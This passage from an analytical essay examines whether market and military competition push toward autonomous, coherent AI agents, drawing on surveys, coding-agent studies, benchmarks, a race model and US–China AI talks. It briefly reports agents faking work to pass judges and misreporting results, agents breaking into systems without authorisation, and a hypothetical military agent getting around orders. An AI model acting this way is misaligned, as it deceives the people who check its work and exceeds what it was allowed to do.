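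The financial gains are harder to find. In 2026, 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their company's earnings before interest and tax to AI, about the same as the 39% in 2025, according to IT Brief Australia. In both years, about 6% credited AI with at least 5% of earnings and called its effect significant.

These questions cover every kind of AI, so the answers don't show how much agents contribute. But large savings from agents should still show up in them. Suppose a company has revenue of $1 billion and costs of $900 million, and so earns $100 million. If agents cut costs by 10% in a department that accounts for 5% of the total, the company saves $4.5 million and its earnings rise by 4.5%. An executive would probably notice that. Either savings of this size are still rare or something else is offsetting them. The cost of running the AI may be part of the explanation, since 20%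 of respondents said operating costs had limited their company's use of it.

Other surveys have found similar results. The economist Nick Bloom said in a statement released by Upwork (2026), a freelance marketplace, that he and his colleagues had surveyed nearly 6,000 executives, most of whom reported little measurable impact from AI so far.

In the McKinsey survey, 60% of respondents still expected their company to invest more in AI over the next year, and 80% said AI had made them more productive personally. A company can have a strong incentive to buy agents before it has earned anything from them, but it may lose that incentive if the profits never come. The survey relies on people's impressions of their own companies, and McKinsey sells advice about AI.

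The 6% who reported large gains were more than three times as likely as the others to be scaling agents in most business functions. They were also more likely to have worked out when a person needs to check an AI's output. This group was only 92 respondents, and the survey doesn't show whether agents made their companies successful or whether companies that were already doing well bought more of them. Still, their answers are closer to the earlier example of the firm that checked only its risky payments than to a rush to remove people.

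### More code, but not much more software

Programmers were the first to use agents widely, so the best measurements of what agents add come from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that write code alongside the programmer; and agents that work alone on a task they are given.

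Many programmers use AI without leaving any public trace, so those who seem not to use it make a poor comparison group. Demirer and colleagues instead matched each adopter with a similarly active programmer from the same week one year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. The increase was about 140% with the first kind of agent added and 180% with both kinds.

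The gains shrank at every step towards a finished product. For programmers who had adopted all three generations of tools, the estimates were:

| Measure | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the people who review the code and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

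output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3).

A is the amount of work AI contributes to a stage of production, and H is the human effort at that stage. The power of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If A and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output by about 21%, and even an infinite A would raise it by only 26%. Beyond that limit, a company can increase output only by hiring more people or by needing less work from the people it has.

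Branwen's argument about the slowest step therefore describes a real constraint, and modest gains so far are compatible with a strong incentive for autonomy. The more code waits for review, the more attractive it becomes to do without reviewers. But weak demand may be another obstacle. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, and found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. If customers don't want more apps, a company that does without reviewers will only produce unwanted apps faster. The data don't show whether the new apps are poor or people just haven't found them yet. They also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where agents may help most.

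*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they completed each month. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit how much anyone used them. It nearly reached the target in the tenth month.

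He and colleagues had records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then adjusted for the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 13 after adopting AI, while those coworkers go from 10 to 11.6. The coworkers' increase can't be due to adopting AI, so the estimated effect is 13 / 11.6, or an increase of about 12%.

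The real estimate was also about 12% when a developer started using AI, and it grew with use, reaching 100% after roughly nine months. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Because the developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, He and colleagues can't be sure of the exact size of the effect. They consider it closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company was so favourable to AI. Pull requests were also the official target, which gives people a reason to produce more of them whether or not they are useful. But the added pull requests were larger than earlier ones, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

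By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many as before, automated reviews covered more pull requests than human reviews did, and more of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Yet the rate at which developers had to undo or repair changes stayed flat. In the earlier calculation, q is the share of cases in which a check prevents a failure. It may have fallen because there was less to catch, or because tired reviewers had stopped looking and either automated reviewers caught the problems or luck kept them from causing failures. Some flaws, especially in security, can take years to be discovered.

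The company called for more code, and human review weakened as the code piled up. Something similar may be happening in open-source projects, which anyone can inspect and contribute to. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with an AI closed without any explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The paper doesn't measure a company's incentives.

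### How long people let agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on autonomy. It analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them with Claude Code, its programming agent. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns got longer. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by early January 2026 that threshold had passed 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled. The increase was gradual and didn't jump when new models came out, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic suggests that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it harder tasks.

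Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's best model at the time could complete a task of nearly five hours, but acknowledges that this isn't directly comparable with the length of a turn. An overhang could mean that demand will grow as people learn to use what the models can already do. It could also mean that most people have short tasks and don't want an agent to run for an hour. Anthropic has an interest in the first interpretation because it sells agents.

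Experienced users give Claude Code more autonomy than new users do, but they still seem to supervise it. New users let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have stopped approving every action and instead watched the work, stepping in when something went wrong. People who trusted agents from the start may also have been more likely to stay for 750 sessions, in which case experience itself explains less of the difference.

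Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), probably because people can't easily approve hundreds of steps one by one. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

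These figures have considerable gaps. They cover one supplier, Claude itself did the classifying, and Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone checked the work afterwards. They also describe the winter of 2025–26, before several more capable models came out.

### Whether agents can finish a paid job

A buyer has little reason to let an agent work unsupervised if its work is usually unacceptable. The Remote Labor Index tests how often AI work is acceptable, using 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a median price of $200 and a median working time of 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

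The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for its Fable 5. Some of the improvement probably came from a better set-up, in which a second AI criticised the work and the first one revised it.

A rate of 15.8% isn't necessarily enough to make the agent worth trying. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If a client spent all of that on a $200 project and hired a freelancer whenever the AI failed, the expected cost would be

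$150 + 0.842 × $200 = $318,

compared with $200 for going straight to the freelancer. At this success rate, a $150 attempt pays for itself only on projects worth more than about $950.

Lower prices could change this quickly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its new model, launched on 17 November, slightly outscored Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. If freelance projects saw a similar reduction and the success rate stayed the same, an attempt would cost $7.50 and save $31.60 on average. The client would then mostly be paying for the time spent checking the work.

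Automating that check has proved difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about the overall success rate of older models. The AI judge then approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted only 6.3%, so at least 65% of the work it approved was unacceptable. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D, and a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D file. A cheap AI checker like the one Bengio proposes would make agents much easier to use without human checking, but at this kind of work the checker has many of the same weaknesses as the agent.

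The index also leaves out work that requires talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that tasks in tests like this are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job.

Brand and Burnham's employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, has since tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the standards that employees have to meet. They still failed, because someone would have had to reject or revise every piece of work. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented this as a discovery about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the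 two newer ones in its title, and none met the standard.

But Hong and colleagues had to remove one task, making simple charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that task. Delegation may well spread this way, with people handing over almost none of a task until the agent is good enough, then most of it at once. If so, current use is a poor guide to use in two years.

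For now, clients are also paying for people who use AI. Upwork found that freelancers who do AI work earn 34% more per hour than those who don't. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets for AI-related projects. Upwork earns its money from freelancers, and the better-paid ones may have taken up AI sooner.

### AI companies as their own customers

The companies that make agents should be the most eager to use them, because they get new models first, don't pay the retail price and employ people who know where the models fail. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures.

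In the same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it. Over half of the 4–8 hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed needed human intervention. That figure excludes failed attempts. With a hypothetical success rate of 60%, the agents would have completed fewer than 30% of all attempts without help.

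Both companies sell agents and are reporting on themselves. In November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* described an experiment in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working operating system. Anthropic ran the experiment and described it itself, shortly before it expected to sell shares to the public. The experiment is better evidence of the model's abilities than of customer demand for them.

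Still, a laboratory that gives work to a bad agent slows its own research, so it has a reason to be careful. Anthropic's internal records suggest that its staff intervened less as Claude Code improved. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the period studied, at least 17% of pull requests contained traceable AI work. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI work, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with it. This gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors classed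 as "fleet operators", presumably because they run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These people were already getting less review before agents arrived, and public code may not resemble the laboratories' most important research. Still, we would expect this decline if heavy users of agents find human review too slow.

### What buyers are paying for

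There is good evidence that demand for autonomy is growing in software, where mistakes are fairly easy to find and undo. Large companies are expanding their use of agents, experienced programmers approve fewer individual steps, and people are reviewing the work less. Outside software, agents are mostly at an early stage and still fail at most whole jobs. The evidence on profit is the weakest. Overall, the evidence gives much stronger support to the prediction that companies will build and use more autonomous agents than to Barnett and colleagues' claim that full automation will win out in virtually every job.

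Almost none of this evidence bears on strict coherence. The surveys counted companies that use agents, the productivity studies counted pull requests and releases, and the judges of freelance work compared finished drawings and videos. An agent with cyclic preferences could do well on all of these measures. Evidence of demand for coherence would be, for example, customers paying more for a model whose preferences stayed consistent when the options improved slightly, or canceling a contract because an agent had traded cost against speed differently from one week to the next.

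The closest thing to it is probably OpenAI's advertising for GPT-6.2 Astra, which said that the model answered 62.5% of the questions on a financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts. Customers plainly want that sort of consistency, but the questions have right answers, so a model can achieve it by making fewer mistakes, without weighing unlike things against each other on a single scale.

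When agents do face such a choice, they often pass it to a person. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped by itself, the most common reason (35% of cases) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. The user can choose the faster approach on Monday and the tidier one on Thursday, so the agent doesn't need a settled view about how much speed is worth.

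## Do governments add to the pressure or restrain it?

Governments buy AI agents, make the rules for the companies that build them, and compete with one another for military power. A government that thinks an agent is too dangerous can forbid every company in its territory from building it, whereas a company can't forbid its rivals from doing so. But a government has no such authority over other governments, so rivalry between states may be harder to resist than profit.

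Suppose two airlines would both prefer to keep their human safety inspectors, but each fears that the other will replace its inspectors with AI and cut its fares. A law can bind both airlines, and a court can fine whichever one breaks it. But no court can enforce a similar rule on two hostile states that would both prefer to keep AI out of their air defences. If only one holds back, it could lose territory in the next war. So even a government that wants restraint may build the system in case its rival does.

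States have some advantages over companies in agreeing to restrain AI. Only a few states can build the most capable AI, so an agreement needs fewer parties. They can use spies and satellites to check on each other, and they can make their own companies comply.

### Competition over the long run

The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls his general theory of this pressure "military–economic adaptationism". It is a version of technological determinism, the view that technology largely follows its own path and shapes society more than society shapes it. Dafoe thinks economic and military competition can make a version of this view true, although scholars mostly use the label "technological determinism" for views they want to dismiss.

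If one state adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, its rivals either adopt it too or lose wealth, influence or land to states that have. Eventually, nearly every surviving power uses the technology, including those whose citizens disliked it.

Dafoe doesn't claim that this always happens. Competition has to be strong enough to punish states that choose differently, and the scale of observation matters even more. Officials in a single ministry will argue, change their minds and cancel projects over five years, yet someone who compares dozens of states over two centuries may still find that almost all of them ended up with similar armies.

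That condition makes it harder to use the theory to predict what happens with AI. The American and Chinese governments will make many of the important decisions, perhaps within a decade, and two governments over ten years are arguably closer to the ministry than to the dozens of states. The theory therefore supports the claim that states will eventually use powerful AI more than it supports the claim that no choice could prevent it. Competition also favours only features that help a state win, so if a coherent agent fights no better than a slightly inconsistent one, military rivalry is no reason to expect the coherent one.

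### How a race wears away precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so lowering s by 0.1 helps a team as much as raising c by 0.1. If μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and lowering safety has little effect on who wins.

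The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. They start with teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

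s = μ / (e × n),

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1.

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, with μ = 1 and e = 1, can choose only between total safety and s = 0.8. If A cuts its precautions and B doesn't, A would win 68% of the time.

| | Value to A | Value to B | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep total safety | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0% |
| Only A cuts | 0.544 | 0.320 | 13.6% |
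| Both cut | 0.400 | 0.400 | 20% |

A and B each do better by cutting, whatever the other does, so both cut and end up worse off than if neither had. If they can cut further, they will keep cutting until s is 0.5. Each then has an expected value of only 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Less hostility would make restraint stable. With e = 0.5, each state gets 0.75 when both keep total safety, and a state that cuts alone gets only 0.704, so neither has a reason to cheat. Inspection would also help. It isn't part of the model, but it is easy to add. Suppose e is 1 again, and B has a probability p of discovering A's cut in time to make the same cut itself. A's expected value from cheating is then

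(1 − p) × 0.544 + p × 0.400,

which is less than 0.5 when p is above about 31%. Inspectors could miss most violations and still make cheating a bad bet. Restraint becomes unstable again if the states hide their work well, or if the race is so short that B finds out only after A has won.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

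| Teams, enmity and μ | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's choice depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. The second team prefers this to losing if s − Δ is greater than s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore keep its own safety level no higher than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

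More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

The harmful information in the table is about how capable the teams are, while the inspectors in the earlier example were looking at precautions. The table therefore doesn't show that secrecy is best. Two governments could make a race safer by opening their safety tests to each other, though boasting about their latest models could make it more dangerous. In practice, however, a safety test often reveals a lot about what a model can do.

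The model assumes that every team races, which greatly limits its value as evidence for inevitability. No team can stay out, and the teams can't agree to build nothing. Armstrong and colleagues show how competition could make builders careless and suggest that agreements could move teams away from this equilibrium.

### What armed forces want from autonomy

Plenty of evidence shows that armed forces want autonomous machines. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. About $9.4 billion of that was for aircraft, including some that people fly by remote control, so the total overstates the demand for machines that make their own decisions.

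The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, regulates but does not ban weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input once activated. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves much room for argument about what is appropriate.

Speed is a large part of the attraction. Iron Dome, Omohundro's example of missile defence, has only seconds to respond to a rocket. In 2020, an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil in simulated dogfights. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, who says that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

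An interceptor or drone of this sort may have complete autonomy for a few minutes, but its objective is narrow and chosen by someone else. It doesn't decide whether to start a war or how to divide public money between defence and schools. Higher up the chain of command, armed forces mostly want AI that analyses and recommends, which makes it a tool.

The difference can disappear under pressure. If an AI sends an officer 200 recommended targets an hour, the officer has 18 seconds for each one and will probably approve nearly all of them. Liao similarly warns that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders in wartime could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

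### Command, accidents and the talks with China

Governments also have strong reasons to keep AI under control. An army that disobeys its government threatens that government, however well it fights. And an accident with a rival's AI can cause damage across borders, so each government has an interest in the other's precautions as well as its own.

These worries were slow to produce an agreement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the United States and China first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, and Xi Jinping seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel. But at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as an academic concern and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally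 suspect a trap when Americans propose limits on any capability. Even so, the two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals because it could break into computer systems. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, listed possible subjects for the dialogue, including uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

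By then, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. He says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

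The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models before the next summit. In the race model, this would be useful information to share, as long as the tests revealed more about precautions than about capability.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that people should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Xi took a broader position in public, saying that the two countries should make sure AI always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer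 China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

The military understanding is weak as it stands. VOA notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how it would work. Bessent's wording also leaves its scope unclear. He wanted people involved in any military decision but ruled out autonomy only for "major" actions, so the two armies could disagree about whether a drone may choose its own targets in a small operation. He also didn't say how much involvement is enough, and the officer with 18 seconds per target might count. Either side would find it hard to catch the other cheating, because a weapon can look exactly the same whether or not a person is in charge of it.

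Still, the two governments publicly conceded that there is something neither should hand over to a machine, even as they competed hard. Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and the Chinese government objected.

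In the race model, such restrictions could help or hurt. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If the restrictions increase its lead to 0.4 and leave enmity unchanged, it can maintain 80%. But if they also raise enmity to 0.8, it can maintain only 50%, and the race is more dangerous than before. A larger lead also helps only if the leader uses it to take precautions. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says that the US is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That is roughly the situation in which the model predicts the most risk.

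### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that states could restrain each other even without trust. In their view, a state would see a rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI as a threat to its survival, and would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The state might begin with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to make the attempt. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

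This could make cheating much less attractive. In the example of the two hostile states, suppose B ruins A's project whenever it catches A cheating, so that A gets 0. A then no longer gains by cheating once B has about an 8% chance of catching it, instead of 31%. But if B also mistakenly ruins A's project in 10% of the cases where A has done nothing wrong, A can expect only 0.45 from honesty, and B needs about a 17% chance of catching A to deter cheating.

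In reality, mistakes could be much worse than that, because a state that loses a data centre to an unprovoked attack may respond with missiles. Nuclear deterrence is also helped by the fact that everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. Nobody has defined an attempt at AI dominance so clearly, and a company may make an important advance by changing its algorithms, which satellites can't see. At most, the threat of attack could delay the few most powerful systems. It wouldn't stop ordinary commercial agents, since no state is likely to bomb a rival for using them.

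Wang is now chief AI officer at Meta, which is trying to build such systems. In an essay on 22 November, he wrote that it is hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. He said researchers would have to depart from the "default path" to avoid handing society over to AI. He evidently doesn't think deterrence has removed that risk.

### Rules at home

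The US government has so far declined to slow its own companies down. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, which he called "almost completely good", though he added that "we have to watch it". Some members of Congress want far more restraint. After Wang's essay appeared, the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

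The administration's main domestic measure is a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. It relies on the companies to police themselves, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could still be useful, since a published audit might warn customers about rare flaws that a trial wouldn't reveal. But a company that expects a large profit from releasing an agent early can ignore the accord without paying a fine.

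Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models, the kind that companies build most agents on. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and order its provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

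For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the largest possible fine is €900 million. If fixing a dangerous flaw would delay a release by six months and cost €2 billion in lost sales, the company might risk the fine. The power to take the model off the European market is a stronger deterrent, because the company could then lose those sales anyway.

None of this stops a company from selling as autonomous an agent as it likes, if it manages the risks well enough. In July, the EU also postponed the act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, because of pressure from industry and worries about competitiveness. And the act doesn't apply to AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where rivalry between states is strongest.

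### Whether rivalry favours coherence

War is probably the best case for the claim that competition makes agents coherent. Bales doubted that anyone would bother to pump money out of an AI, but an enemy has a strong reason to look for inconsistencies and may have years to find them. Suppose an air-defence system will leave target A for B, B for C, and C for A. An attacker who learns this can send three cheap decoys and keep the system switching between them while the real missile gets through. Libert and colleagues found that rewording a situation could reverse a model's decision, which an enemy could also exploit by planting suitably worded messages.

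Armed forces will therefore pay to remove such faults. But this only requires the system to be consistent about the things an enemy can affect, in the kind of battle it was built for. The air-defence system's designers don't need to specify how many lost aircraft would justify a trade agreement, because no enemy can exploit that gap.

A government has good reasons not to want an agent that answers such questions by itself. Generals, ministers, courts and allies all have a say in how a country fights, and they often disagree. A minister may order a strike on Monday, accepting some risk to civilians to stop an attack, and forbid the same strike on Tuesday after talks have begun. The armed forces need a system that follows both orders. An agent with its own fixed way of weighing civilian lives against military targets might treat Tuesday's order as a mistake and try to get around it.

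An obedient agent can also be coherent. If it cares only about carrying out the latest lawful order, it could satisfy all four axioms, and its behaviour would change whenever the orders did. But a military buyer can get obedience from a system that doesn't satisfy the axioms, by limiting what the system can do and testing whether it stops when told to. Omohundro's *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* proposes using mathematical proof to build autonomous systems that are safe but limited. A government that fears losing command of its own weapons has a strong incentive to buy such systems.

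The incentive is weaker when obedience slows a system down. If a system that waits for permission loses to one that doesn't, a state at war may stop requiring permission, and its rival will probably do the same. Both sides' weapons would then be more autonomous, but their goals and habits would stay the same. Rivalry would add more pressure toward coherence if wars came to depend on a single AI agent planning a whole campaign over months, trading off fuel, ammunition, deception and diplomacy. An inconsistent planner would then waste resources that a consistent enemy would save. But generals already run campaigns through staffs that disagree with each other, and a government could divide the planning among several AI systems in the same way.

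## Have societies held back from profitable technologies?

Governments and companies may want to hold back a technology and still fail. Barnett and colleagues, whose company works to automate jobs, argue from history that restraint will fail whenever a technology gives its users a large enough advantage. This is a stronger form of technological determinism than Dafoe's, which relies on rivals punishing any state that holds back.

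People who argue that societies rarely hold back from profitable technologies point out that inventors often make the same thing at the same time, that civilisations with no contact end up with similar technologies, and that governments have usually failed to suppress useful inventions. Their explanation for the exceptions, called the substitutes rule here, is that people can give up a technology if a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price, or if the gains would take decades to arrive.

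### Two inventors on the same day

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that several people normally make the same scientific discovery independently, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing an almost identical design. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium on different continents. In a more recent example, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

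These stories show that no single inventor was indispensable. If Bell had never worked on the telephone, people would still have had telephones. But Bell and Gray both wanted to build one, and nobody was trying to stop them. We can't learn from their story what would have happened if everyone capable of building a telephone had been unwilling or forbidden to try.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading the pattern of multiple independent invention can be. Suppose that 100 technologies are feasible. Sixty of them attract plenty of interest, and each gets three successful inventors on average, with the number varying at random. Then about 3 of the sixty get no inventor, 9 get one and 48 get two or more. Nobody works on the other forty, because of a law, a taboo or a lack of interest. A historian who studied only the 57 technologies that were invented would find that 84% of them had more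 than one independent inventor, and might wrongly conclude that feasible technologies nearly always appear, even though 43 of the 100 never did.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that a technology will appear if many people try to build it, but whether they try is partly up to them. Luke Drago makes this point about AI in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and his co-founders. Google chose to publish the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors didn't expect a return. Drago thinks choices like these brought advanced AI forward by decades. Someone else might have made similar choices later, but even if that made the invention inevitable, its timing still depended on what people chose.

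### Toys with wheels

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a society that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Yet like the Spanish, the Aztecs had irrigated farms, cities on a grid, currency, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues conclude that the problems a society faces often have only one efficient solution.

Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The Maya built paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long and almost perfectly straight, but had no carts. Historians often explain this by the lack of suitable animals, but people can push a wheelbarrow themselves. The Incas even had llamas, but loaded cargo onto their backs. Drago also points out that many societies never developed a state or a complex bureaucracy, because they found other ways to coordinate.

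Both sides can find plenty of examples, so it helps to ask what would make convergence likely. *Are technologies inevitable* suggests that the number of possible technologies is enormous, that people explore them haphazardly, and that whichever gets an early lead often keeps it. These points favour Drago. But if only a few possible technologies are useful, people who start in different places may still arrive at the same ones.

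Whether economic incentives make coherent AI agents inevitable depends a lot on how many designs are useful. An office that needs chairs could have a manager order them with the help of an AI drafting tool, use an agent that asks before spending more than $500, or use an agent that works alone but handles deliveries inconsistently. These designs differ in cost, but all have some use. Convergence on some kind of capable AI is therefore much more plausible than convergence on strictly coherent agents.

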